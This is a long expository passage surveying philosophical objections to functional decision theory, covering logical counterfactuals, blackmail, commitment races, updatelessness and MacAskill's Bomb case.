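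But the question about FDT's recommendation is the hard one. If FDT recommends one box in Newcomb's problem, then "FDT recommends two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do reason from falsehoods. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By this standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and, Schwarz added, even a round square.

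The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He tried to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he ended up imagining a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value. To compare her options, an agent instead needs a world just like ours except for the result of one calculation.

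She might try to avoid this by trusting only what is easy to prove. Under one such proposal, if "if I did this, that would happen" has a much shorter proof than its opposite, then it is true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this goes wrong. The agent chooses between act 1, which pays 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not, and act 2, which pays 5. It takes act 1 if it can prove from those axioms that act 1 would pay 10, and otherwise it takes act 2.

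The axioms are consistent, as far as anyone knows, so act 1 would pay 10. Yet the axioms prove that it would pay 0. Suppose the agent took act 1. It must then have found its proof, and the axioms are strong enough to prove that it did. They therefore prove that the agent takes act 1 and gets 10, which it can get only if they are consistent. So they prove their own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed that only inconsistent axioms of this kind can do that, and if the axioms are inconsistent, act 1 pays 0. There is no proof that act 1 would pay 10, so the proposal gives the wrong answer, and the agent takes act 2 and gets 5.

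### Incoherent probabilities

Schwarz also doubted that an agent's probabilities would still be coherent while she was supposing an impossible output. Coherence requires anyone who is certain of some premises to be certain of whatever they entail. When Fiona, who follows FDT, supposes that her function returns "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since she still has to do sums. But if arithmetic entails that the function returns "one box", she is giving zero probability to a consequence of what she is certain of.

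Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could adapt to functional decision theory a representation theorem that Joyce had proved for causal decision theory. Such a theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain modest constraints behaves as if she were maximising expected utility. One such constraint is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Joyce's theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act, and that the act occurs in the situation she is supposing.

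FDT seems to violate the second assumption as well as the first. To decide whether to refuse a blackmailer, Fiona imagines her function returning "refuse". The blackmailer would probably have foreseen this and left her alone, so in most of the worlds she imagines, she doesn't refuse anyone. If the theorem fails for FDT, the theory would lack a general argument that its rivals have, though this wouldn't show that FDT gives bad advice.

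Schwarz also asked how far the supposition extends. Suppose FDT gives one output for one problem and a different output for a second. When an agent imagines the first output changing, does the second stay the same? If it doesn't, she might choose an act in the first problem because of the benefits of some other act in the second.

In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) describes a case where the answer makes a large difference. A thousand agents run the same deterministic program and can't communicate, but each knows her own serial number. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, and the volunteers get nothing. If FDT chooses one act at a time, it is unclear what it would recommend, but loops thinks each agent would treat the function's output for her own number as independent of its output for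 the others. In that case nobody would volunteer, so nobody would get anything.

If FDT instead chooses a whole policy, the best policies have exactly one volunteer and give the other 999 agents a million dollars each. There are a thousand such policies, one for each serial number. Like Dai's numbered copies, the agents will all break the tie in the same way, but Yudkowsky and Soares's published theory doesn't determine which of them has to pay.

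### Supposing a different algorithm

Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes in this situation. Such agents are possible even if she isn't one.

Alexander Kocurek developed this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although he favours CDT. When we say "if the winner had been French", we usually imagine that somebody else won the race, not that the Kenyan who won it was French. Similarly, "if my algorithm had returned two boxes" can mean "if I had had a different algorithm, one that returns two boxes", which is not mathematically impossible. A predictor that examined that other algorithm would have left the closed box empty, so the agent still has a reason to take one box. Kocurek argues that this reading also preserves FDT's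 advice to smoke in the lesion case and to stay in Damascus.

The reading suits most people, because they don't know exactly what algorithm they use, but not an agent who is certain which function represents her reasoning and would remain certain whatever it returned. Kocurek says this might be true of an artificial agent that can read its own source code, or of a decision theorist so convinced by FDT that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. FDT's inventors first wanted a theory for artificial agents.

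Twins raise another problem. If an agent supposes that she has a different algorithm, she must also decide whether her twin has a different one. The natural answer is yes if someone copied both from the same program. But if she imagines only her own program being different, she will defect, like the updateless causal agent in MacDermott and colleagues' table. The new reading removes the impossibility but doesn't determine which other systems would have changed along with her, which the logical graph was supposed to settle.

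For agents who do know their own function, Kocurek has an answer to Schwarz's worry about probabilities. A theorist can, without contradicting herself, describe an agent who accepts a contradiction, because "not" may mean something different in the agent's thinking than in hers. Her description can obey the ordinary rules of probability even when the agent is certain of something that sounds like "A and not A".

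Kocurek also thinks we can understand impossible suppositions as changes in what our symbols mean. To suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 3159, we would reinterpret the symbols so that the sentence is true, then see what else is true under the new interpretation. This doesn't yield a unique answer, because one reinterpretation might change only the result of this sum, while another might change every sum on which a bank or a bridge depends. Kocurek acknowledges that which interpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which ones serve them best.

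### Predictors who go by nationality

MacAskill's other objections concern the idea that a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. A predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, so she could go by nationality alone if Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take two. She could also go by your past behaviour, or paint a box your favourite colour because she knows you will struggle not to pick it up. None of these methods involves anything like running your algorithm. MacAskill concluded that FDT recommends taking two boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason to accept the theory.

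Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in these cases. Levinstein and Soares had already accepted it for a predictor who looks at eye colour. MacAskill replied that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the argument for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her prediction.

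It seems to depend on this more than he allows. A Scot who knows that the predictor considers only nationality also knows that the closed box is full, so she can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Even EDT recommends this, since she learns nothing about the box from her choice that she didn't already know from her nationality.

One-boxing is more appealing when the agent has no idea how the predictor works, but then FDT can recommend it too. Timeless decision theory recommended one-boxing if the predictor's computation had more than a 0.1% chance of matching the agent's. An agent who follows FDT can likewise consider how likely it is that the prediction depends on her function. This reply assumes that there is a fact about whether it does. MacAskill said that Yudkowsky and Soares had not said enough to identify one, and called FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory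 note".

### From a lesion to a predictor in small steps

The lack of a definition also makes it hard to distinguish mere correlation from prediction. MacAskill imagines a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, that inclines people to take one box and also puts money in the closed box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the condition instead works through another agent, who checks whether you have it and fills the box if you do, FDT's defenders will presumably call this a prediction and recommend taking one box. It seems arbitrary for the recommendation to change because the same influence passes through another agent.

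There are many cases in between. The other agent might only partly understand what she is doing, or not understand it at all. Or we could start with the bare physical condition and make it more complicated in small steps until it amounts to a predictor. FDT's advice has to change somewhere along the way, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical difference could determine which choice is rational.

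A sudden change of advice is not a defect in itself. EDT also switches from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but the two choices are worth the same at that point, so an agent near it has little at stake. FDT makes a much bigger jump if subjunctive dependence is all or nothing. Taking one box is $1,000 worse than taking both if there is no dependence, and $999,000 better if there is dependence and the predictor is perfect. The agent could avoid the jump by assigning a gradually rising probability to the hypothesis that the prediction depends on her function, but there would still have to be a fact about whether it does.

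### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means abroad, and nothing inside the machines settles that. If it means the same as it does here, the foreign machine works out each sum and then reverses the sign of the answer, so the algorithms differ. If people abroad use the sign to mark positive numbers, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs.

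Whether a predictor who simulates you has run your algorithm also depends on how we interpret the simulation's inputs and outputs. So FDT recommends one box under one interpretation and two under another, and MacAskill considers the choice of interpretation arbitrary.

Philosophers have tried to say when a physical process carries out a particular computation, but most of their accounts allow one process to carry out a great many computations at once. MacAskill points out that part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as an agent's decision algorithm. If the agent then imagines her algorithm returning a different output, she has to imagine the economy changing too, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice of boxes.

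Demski replied that the problems behind this indeterminacy also affect other decision theories. For instance, if a program follows EDT and can prove what it will do, it can't assign a value to any other act.

CDT faces a version of the problem too. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) shows this with a story about delivery robots in the asteroid belt. A robot launches a pizza on a route that takes an hour, and the customer sues, claiming that a shorter route would have taken 15 minutes. As evidence, the customer presents a simulation of the launch with a different initial velocity. The robot objects that a complete simulation would include the robot itself. Since its program led it to choose the long route, no accurate simulation could contain a launch on the short one. The judge sides with the customer because every delivery robot plans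 its routes with simulations that leave out the robot, as the customer's does. A robot that tries to plan with a complete simulation only simulates itself starting another simulation, and so on until the program runs out of memory.

CDT usually needs only a limited model, in which the agent's act is a setting she can adjust. FDT's model also has to include the predictor, who may be running a copy of the agent. When the agent adjusts her own act, she then needs to know whether to adjust the copy's too. So Demski is right that the older theories share the problem, but FDT has to address it in many cases where they don't.

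### Taylor's case that the counterfactuals do not exist

The most sweeping criticism comes from Jessica Taylor, who writes on LessWrong as jessicata. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), she asks you to imagine discovering that you are a robot with source code A. You believe you can do either X or Y, and you do X. Later you run A on the observations you had made, and it returns X. To say what would have happened if you had done Y, assuming your code would still have been A, you have to describe a world in which A returns something it does not return.

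Taylor offers two ways to avoid describing such a world. One is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. The other, which is close to the reading Schwarz and Kocurek favour, is to say that if you had done Y, your source code would have been different. The smallest change would replace A with a program that differs only in returning Y in this one situation, but the agent would still have to decide whether the predictor's copy would have changed too.

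Another approach is to ignore some of what we know. According to *clarifying logical counterfactuals*, a complete description of an agent and her surroundings is normally consistent with only one act, so there is nothing to decide. If we erase part of the description, the rest is consistent with several acts, which we can compare. This avoids impossible worlds, but somebody has to choose what to erase. If we erase the agent's algorithm and keep the contents of the closed box, taking both boxes is better. If we also erase the contents, taking one box may be better.

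Taylor returned to the subject in October 2026 with *A cat-belling problem for FDT*. The title refers to a fable in which mice agree that they would be safer if the cat wore a bell, but none can say how to put it on. Taylor criticizes the formula in the 2017 paper, not timeless or updateless decision theory. Taylor assumes a consistent mathematical theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that can prove true statements about what programs return. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes something false about a program, for example that it returns Y when it actually returns X. The theory can prove that the program returns X, so adding the supposition produces a contradiction.

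Yudkowsky and Soares had written as if researchers might one day learn to calculate these counterfactuals. Taylor argues that the problem is at least difficult and philosophical, and thinks it is not well posed. On this view, computational logical counterfactuals don't exist, and nobody can make FDT precise because it needs them.

Taylor's argument is persuasive against the idea that logic alone determines what would follow from a false output, but it doesn't rule out a convention for choosing among the possible answers. Kocurek lists several accounts of impossible suppositions that philosophers have developed. Some compare impossible worlds by their similarity to ours, and others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. The difficulty is justifying the choice of one account over another, especially when they lead to different conclusions about what an agent should do.

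### Looking for matches one can test

Pragmatic FDT, a variant proposed in July 2026 after the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked FDT, does not need a general definition of "same algorithm". The agent first works out what CDT would recommend and how much that choice would be worth. She then looks for processes in the world that probably match her own decision process once she relabels their inputs and outputs. For each match, she finds her best choice assuming the other process will make the corresponding choice, and she weights the value of her choice by the probability that the match is real. If the highest weighted value is greater than the value of CDT's choice, she makes the choice with that weighted value. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

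MacAskill's calculators match under a simple relabelling that adds or removes a minus sign, so the agent doesn't need to know whether they "really" run the same algorithm. She also has no reason to worry about the US economy unless she can find a match between it and her own reasoning and see how to benefit from that match.

She looks for matches using the methods people already use to compare programs. Two copies of the same code are an easy case, although a hardware fault could still make them behave differently. If she can't see inside a process, she can feed it many inputs and look for one on which it acts differently from her. If a predictor claims a long record of success, she can run randomised trials to test whether it tracks people's decisions or only something correlated with them, such as a gene. The match need not be complete. To cooperate with her twin, she only needs to know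 that they will both cooperate or both defect.

This changes the analysis of MacAskill's series of predictors. If the predictor goes by nationality, he doesn't match the agent's decision process, so she takes both boxes. She usually does the same if he is a shrewd judge of character, because his intuition tracks her reasoning only roughly. If he simulates her, she takes one box. If she can also tell whether she is in the simulation, her best plan is to take one box inside it and both boxes outside it. The advice changes twice, each time because the agent has gained or lost a connection between her decision and the prediction that she can use.

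The proposal still relies on an unexplained supposition. Once the agent finds a match, she supposes that the other process would change with her choice, though both may be deterministic. She avoids contradictions by following a fixed procedure and not examining the supposition too closely. This approach fails when a predictor rewards her for picking her second-best option, or when a match exists only if she can't find it.

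As stated, the rule's comparison with CDT can also lead the agent back to taking both boxes. Suppose she is sure that the predictor has simulated her and almost sure that she will take one box. She then thinks the closed box is almost certainly full, so taking both boxes is worth nearly $1,001,000 under CDT, while acting on the match is worth only $1,000,000. To avoid this result, she would have to calculate the value of two-boxing on the assumption that the predictor foresaw it, which means using the match from the start.

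### Kosoy's alternative

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies mathematical models of learning agents, proposed a more formal replacement for FDT called disambiguative decision theory. FDT requires a separate probability distribution for each policy, giving what would happen if the agent's function returned that policy. Kosoy's agent has a single belief, which may include several probability distributions. The agent evaluates each policy under the worst distribution its belief allows, counting losses only in outcomes consistent with that policy, and picks the policy with the smallest loss.

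In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, let the agent's loss be the amount by which her winnings fall short of $1,001,000. Her belief includes one distribution in which she takes one box and it is full, for a loss of $1,000, and another in which she takes both boxes and the closed one is empty, for a loss of $1,000,000. Each policy is consistent with only one of these distributions, so she can compare their losses and take one box without supposing that a function returns something it does not.

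The version with transparent boxes is harder. Assume that the agent always takes both boxes when she sees that the second is empty, so she only has to decide whether to leave the $1,000 when she sees that the second is full. Finding the second box empty and taking both is consistent with either policy, because the policies differ only in what she does when that box is full. Both policies therefore have a loss of $1,000,000, and she is indifferent between them, whereas FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

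Kosoy's theory does better if the agent plays many times and the predictor sometimes fills the box for people who would take both. If the predictor does this 1% of the time, someone who always takes both has a 63% chance of seeing at least one full box in 100 rounds. When she sees one, she also takes the $1,000, which rules out a policy of leaving it. The two policies become easier to tell apart as the game goes on, and with enough rounds Kosoy's theory agrees with FDT.

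Kosoy proved agreement after enough rounds for a broad class of problems, including every problem in which the outcome can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. Kosoy considers this restriction natural, because an agent who finds herself in a situation she thought impossible should conclude that she was wrong about which problem she was facing. Counterfactual mugging and the termite letter satisfy the restriction.

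The formalism requires less than FDT does, but the agent must still start with a belief that links each policy to the right results. Kosoy argues that an agent can learn such a belief from experience, which no one has shown for FDT's counterfactuals. This helps less in a one-off problem, because the proof of agreement relies on repetition. Adding the same amount to every loss can also change the agent's choice, which never happens in ordinary expected-utility theory. Kosoy describes an idealised version without this defect, but thinks no agent could learn to follow it, because a slight change in probabilities can abruptly change its advice.

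Judging a new theory by how often it agrees with FDT is also somewhat odd, since Kosoy regards FDT as ill defined too. Kosoy therefore proposed testing instead whether an agent would ever do better by binding herself in advance. A causal agent would in Newcomb's problem, and an evidential agent would before the termite letter arrived. An agent following the idealised version of Kosoy's theory would not in any problem that meets the restriction.

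## Threats and rival commitments, 2018 to 2026

Even with a precise definition, functional decision theory (FDT) would give advice that many people find hard to accept. Schwarz's main example is blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT is supposed to tell you to refuse, because if you were the kind of person who refuses, the blackmailer would probably have foreseen it and left you alone. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because you are already being blackmailed, and your choice can't change that.

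The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well but not perfectly, so even someone who would refuse can receive the demand. You are also certain that nothing like this will happen to you again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers.

### When refusing is the better policy

Whether FDT really advises you to refuse depends on numbers that Schwarz left out. Let r be the probability that the blackmailer threatens someone who would refuse, and p the probability that he threatens someone who would pay. If he always carries out his threat when a victim refuses, the average losses are:

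Would refuse: r × cost of ruin

Would pay: p × price

Refusing to pay is the better policy only if refusers lose less to threats on average than payers do. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the threatener demands $1, refusers must receive threats less than a millionth as often as payers.

Few blackmailers could be that accurate. Suppose this one demands $1 from exactly the people he expects to pay, and judges 99% of payers and 99% of refusers correctly. Payers then lose 99 cents on average and refusers lose $10,000, so under FDT you should pay, as Schwarz says. You should refuse the $1 demand only if he misjudges fewer than about one person in a million. If he is 99% accurate, refusing is the better policy only when he demands more than about $10,101.

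The condition is easier to meet if blackmailers don't carry out every threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, pointed out that carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener, so he has to make it plausible that he would do it. A blackmailer who publishes your secret gains nothing by it and reveals himself as a blackmailer. If he follows through only one time in ten, refusing is better as long as refusers are threatened less than a hundred-thousandth as often as payers.

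So FDT gives the advice Schwarz objects to only if the blackmailer almost never misjudges people, and if you are someone who refuses, you face the choice only because he has misjudged you. One of FDT's defenders argued in the comments on Schwarz's post that such situations are either impossible or too rare to count against the theory. Another suggested that the blackmailer may be imagining how you would respond, and that if you refuse, you probably exist only in his imagination. Schwarz replied that a person can be sure of being real, and that no choice could make her merely hypothetical. His reply seems right if the blackmailer judges people by their records and reputations, as human blackmailers do.

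Schwarz conceded that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises. But as with the twins, Schwarz would change what the agent cares about instead of her decision theory. If a follower of CDT is so proud that she would rather be ruined than submit, CDT recommends refusing. Blackmailers who know this will mostly leave her alone. When one misjudges her, she loses as much as a follower of FDT would, but by her own values she has made the better choice. However, she has to value her pride at nearly $1,000,000, which is a large change to make to someone's values to save her from paying $1.

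### A predictor with something to gain

The July 2026 case for pragmatic FDT included an argument that puzzles like this one belong to game theory. The predictor in the ordinary Newcomb's problem foresees what you will actually do, while a blackmailer predicts what you *would* do if he threatened you, and makes the threat only if he likes the answer. Anyone who acts on the second kind of prediction, such as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, is in effect another player choosing the best response to your policy.

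Game theorists are used to policies that sometimes hurt the people who follow them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject lopsided offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. The responder loses money whenever she rejects an offer, but she can end up richer overall if proposers expect her to reject bad ones.

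Ransomware works similarly. Criminals can lock a company's data and demand $100 to release it. A failed attack wastes their effort and may attract the police, so they attack only companies they expect to pay. Suppose a company would refuse to pay, and criminals misjudge this and attack it only once in a trillion trillion times. The company loses its data that one time, but its policy of refusing prevents an attack every other time. Critics of FDT judge the company's choice after the attack, while defenders judge its policy.

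This explains why good policies can require acts that look foolish, but it doesn't show that the company should refuse once its data is locked. Game theorists usually dismiss a threat or promise that a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came, and a plan to refuse even when refusing would be ruinous has the same weakness.

Nicolas Macé notes that a problem with a perfect predictor can be read as a game in which the agent moves first and the predictor, having seen her move, makes its best response. FDT's advice assumes that a blackmailer will also move second, but he could instead commit to threatening everyone and always carrying out the threat, whatever he predicts. Both r and p are then 1, so refusing costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1, and FDT recommends paying.

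But if blackmailers can foresee that FDT's followers will pay a blackmailer who threatens everyone, they have a reason to threaten everyone. If the followers can foresee this, they have a reason to refuse anyway, so that nobody gains by becoming such a blackmailer. Each side wants the other to take its policy as given, and FDT doesn't determine which side should do so.

### Commitment races

The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose your payoffs are as follows, and the other driver's are the same with the roles reversed.

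| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0 | −1 |
| You go straight | 5 | −100 |

In a game of chicken, if the other driver sees you throw your steering wheel out of the window, his best response is to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts have a reason to make such binding commitments as early as possible. Kokotajlo called these agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves, however unfairly those threats arose, unless their reputation matters enough to stop them.

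An agent loses the race to commit if she learns of her rival's commitment before making her own. She can learn of it just by working out what he is likely to do, so she can lose even if she commits earlier by the clock. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore put her at a disadvantage. This gives both agents a reason to commit while they still know very little, and if they do so in ignorance of each other, neither can give way.

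Kokotajlo worried most about AI systems that can rewrite their own code. Two such systems, A and B, might each resolve to punish bullies and only later discover that they disagree about what bullying is. Suppose they can choose a plan worth 5 to A and 10 to B, a plan worth 10 to A and nothing to B, or a lottery between the two. If they can't agree, both get nothing. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains, maximises the product of the two payoffs, so it selects the first plan. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so it selects a lottery worth about 6.7 to each. If A is committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, each regards the other's honest demand as bullying, and they fight.

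Kokotajlo argued that even an intelligent system could make this mistake, because the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought enough to see the danger. He also answered the objection that damaging fights are fairly rare among people, saying that a program can bind itself more easily and credibly than a person can, and may have less to fear from retaliation. These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but they don't show that such races are likely, and Kokotajlo was not certain that they were a major problem.

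Adopting updateless decision theory is like making many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at the time. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless soon after learning about the idea, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

### Why updateless agents can still crash

An updateless agent never needs to bind herself, but Soto (2024) argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that she faces the same difficulty as the agents in these races when she chooses her policy. If her policy is to watch the other driver and swerve whenever he goes straight, she will never crash, but he can get his way by committing to go straight. He can't manipulate her if her policy ignores what he does, but then she may crash.

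Which policy is better depends on her prior. Let h be the probability she gives to the other driver going straight whatever she does, and suppose that he otherwise swerves. Her two simplest policies are then worth:

Always go straight: 5 × (1 − h) − 100 × h

Always swerve: −h

Going straight is better if h is below about 4.8%. If two updateless drivers each start out thinking the other is this unlikely to go straight, both commit to going straight and they crash. Each has followed the better of these policies by her own prior, which is all that updateless decision theory guarantees.

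Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never need to avoid information, because she can respond to whatever she learns as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that this doesn't solve the problem, because the agent must still decide in advance which facts may influence her acts, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Another reader said that this creates a dilemma, because if you would swerve for a program that always goes straight, your opponents will turn themselves into such programs, but if you wouldn't, you will crash into any that already exist.

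Greater intelligence might not help. Soto pointed out that a program that gets better at Go will beat more people but won't find it any easier to beat a copy of itself. More intelligent agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. Soto thought it unlikely that most superintelligent agents would end up equally updateless and able to avoid such races. This is a guess about minds nobody has studied, but it counts against assuming that intelligence alone will solve the problem.

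### Proposed remedies

A reader of Soto's post suggested that agents should be updateless about what they observe but not about what they calculate. Such an agent could still pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. She would refuse to pay Omega if the bet were on a digit of pi that she had already worked out, but the reader was willing to accept that loss. Soto doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between observation and calculation, but worried more that other agents might refuse to follow the rule if they could gain by ignoring what they had calculated about their rivals.

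Another proposal is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Each agent then confirms or withdraws hers, and can take into account what the others have decided. This gives agents time to notice that their commitments conflict, but it delays everyone and can start a new race to confirm first.

An agent can also give in *most* of the time. In Chicken, a fair arrangement would be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. Suppose the other driver commits to going straight instead. If you always swerve, he gets 5. If you swerve with a probability of 97%, he can expect:

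0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85

He would have done better to agree to the coin toss. Your average is −3.97, compared with −1 if you always swerve and −100 if you never do. The method also limits the losses from honest disagreements. If you think $5 is a fair share of $10 and someone insists on $5.50, you can accept nine times in ten. He then expects only $4.95, and the deal fails one time in ten instead of every time.

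This is a sensible compromise, but the agent still has to do something that looks foolish at the time. Once the other driver's steering wheel is gone, a 3% chance of going straight can only hurt the agent. A follower of CDT would swerve, and the other driver, knowing this, would throw his wheel away.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that commitment races were a minor difficulty for artificial superintelligence (ASI), because an agent could escape a rival's influence by committing herself before simulating him. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and fell back on the weaker claim that the solution might keep a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

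### A thousand agents with the same program

These remedies all require the rivals to share some standard, such as an idea of what is fair. Agents who run the same program share one automatically, as in the volunteer's dilemma described by loops in November 2026. If any of the 1,000 agents in that dilemma pays $1 to volunteer, every agent who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000.

Without serial numbers, the agents are all in the same situation, so their deterministic program makes them all do the same thing. They lose $1 each if they all volunteer and nothing if none of them do, so under every reasonable theory, none of them should volunteer. If they could choose at random, followers of FDT would each volunteer with the optimal probability of about 0.7%, which gives about seven volunteers on average and is worth roughly $992,000 to each agent.

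If FDT chooses whole policies, its followers can use serial numbers to do even better without any randomness. A single volunteer brings their average payoff to about $999,000, while followers of CDT and EDT still get nothing.

Suppose the program's rule for breaking ties picks agent 1. She sees her number, pays her dollar and gets nothing, while the other 999 agents become millionaires. If she alone kept her dollar, nobody would get the million, but she would be $1 better off. Before seeing her number, she would have wanted every agent to follow FDT, but once she knows the tie goes against her, she has no selfish reason to adopt it. loops compares her to someone asked to pay in counterfactual mugging.

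FDT does not consider whether this is fair to agent 1. It also assumes that she cares only about her own money. Most people would gladly pay $1 to make 999 others rich, so the feeling that she should volunteer may come more from kindness than from any decision theory.

Like Dai's numbered copies, the agents succeed only because they share a program. A blackmailer and his victim don't share a program, and they want different outcomes.

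### Refusing threats in practice

People often shorten FDT's advice to "never give in to blackmail", but this leaves open what counts as blackmail. A participant in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* observed that a promise not to blow up your car could be described as a charitable gift. The payoffs alone don't distinguish a threat from an offer to trade, because refusing either one leaves you worse off than accepting it.

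FDT doesn't need the word "threat". Suppose a neighbour asks for $1,000 to stop playing the drums at night. If she plays because she enjoys it, a reputation for refusing won't make her stop, and paying may be worthwhile. If she took up the drums only because she expected you to pay, she wouldn't have started had you been someone who refuses. But it can be hard to tell these cases apart, and a neighbour who wants your money has a reason to learn to enjoy drumming.

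*Iran and FDT*, a forum post, argues that the anti-blackmail reasoning works well in theory but badly for real states. It describes Iran as the closest thing to a state that never gives in, and says the country is much worse off than it could have been. Iran's troubles can't show how many threats it would have faced if it had been known for giving in. Still, refusing works only if other governments recognise the policy and make fewer threats because of it, and a real state can't count on either.

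A small group that the press calls the Zizians reportedly made refusal a rule of life. The Nation (2025) traced the group's beliefs to technology forums and reported that a shootout with the US Border Patrol that January had brought the number of deaths linked to it to six. Some members face allegations of killing. Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), which introduces an investigation by Wired, lists timeless decision theory among the elements of the story. *The Zizians*, an explainer website and not a news outlet, claims that members think it is never valid to surrender, and that they reached this view by stretching FDT's idea that one chooses strategies instead of outcomes. FDT itself recommends refusing only when being someone who refuses makes threats rare enough to justify the cost. It recommends giving in when the other side would act the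 same way regardless, as police officers making an arrest usually would.

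## The Bomb case and its replies, 2019 to 2026

Someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer can at least say that people like her give blackmailers less reason to make threats. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill described a case he called Bomb, in which the agent has no such consolation.

You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would choose, and she put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted you would take Right. She gets it wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and so put the bomb in Left.

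You are the last person in the universe, and you have a happy life. You know that nobody will ever predict your choices again, so taking Left can't deter anyone or earn you a useful reputation.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the predictor's simulation. The box would then be empty, and you would save $100. MacAskill considered this recommendation much less plausible than even the worst advice CDT or EDT gives.

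### The two policies judged in advance

FDT's advice makes more sense from the point of view of someone who hasn't yet seen the boxes. Assume that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb, and that you take Left whenever you find it empty. Let D be the sum of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. Your two possible policies then cost:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
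|---|---|---|
| Take Left despite a bomb | Left is empty, costs nothing | Left has a bomb, costs D |
| Take Right if there is a bomb | Left has a bomb, costs $100 | Left is empty, costs nothing |

The predictor is wrong once in 10²⁴ cases, so the average costs are:

Take Left despite a bomb: D ÷ 10²⁴

Take Right if there is a bomb: just under $100

The Left policy is better if D is less than about $10²⁶, which is nearly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If all eight billion people alive had this policy and faced the boxes once a second, one of them would burn to death about every four million years. FDT would recommend Right to someone who wouldn't accept any risk of burning to death for any sum of money, but that person also couldn't drive across town to save $100, because driving carries some risk of burning to death.

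The person who has seen the bomb, however, will certainly die if she takes Left, and the $100 that her policy would nearly always have saved is no use to her.

Some of the horror may come from the numbers. One of MacAskill's readers suspected that most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The reader proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the Left policy costs $10 on average and the Right policy costs $99. Under FDT, a person who can see the fine in the Left box should still pay $1,000 instead of $100. This advice is less shocking than the advice about the bomb, but the same objection applies to both.

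### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill based his objection on a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield should take the act that yields most. He thought nobody needs a theory of expected utility to make such a choice, and that any plausible decision theory should respect the principle.

FDT violates it because the agent doesn't use her observations to rule out possibilities. When she considers taking Left, she includes the worlds in which Left is empty, even though she knows she isn't in one. Those worlds are so much more probable that they determine her choice.

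One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answered that people are certain of whatever they count as evidence, and that even if they weren't, he could state a similar principle for someone who is almost certain.

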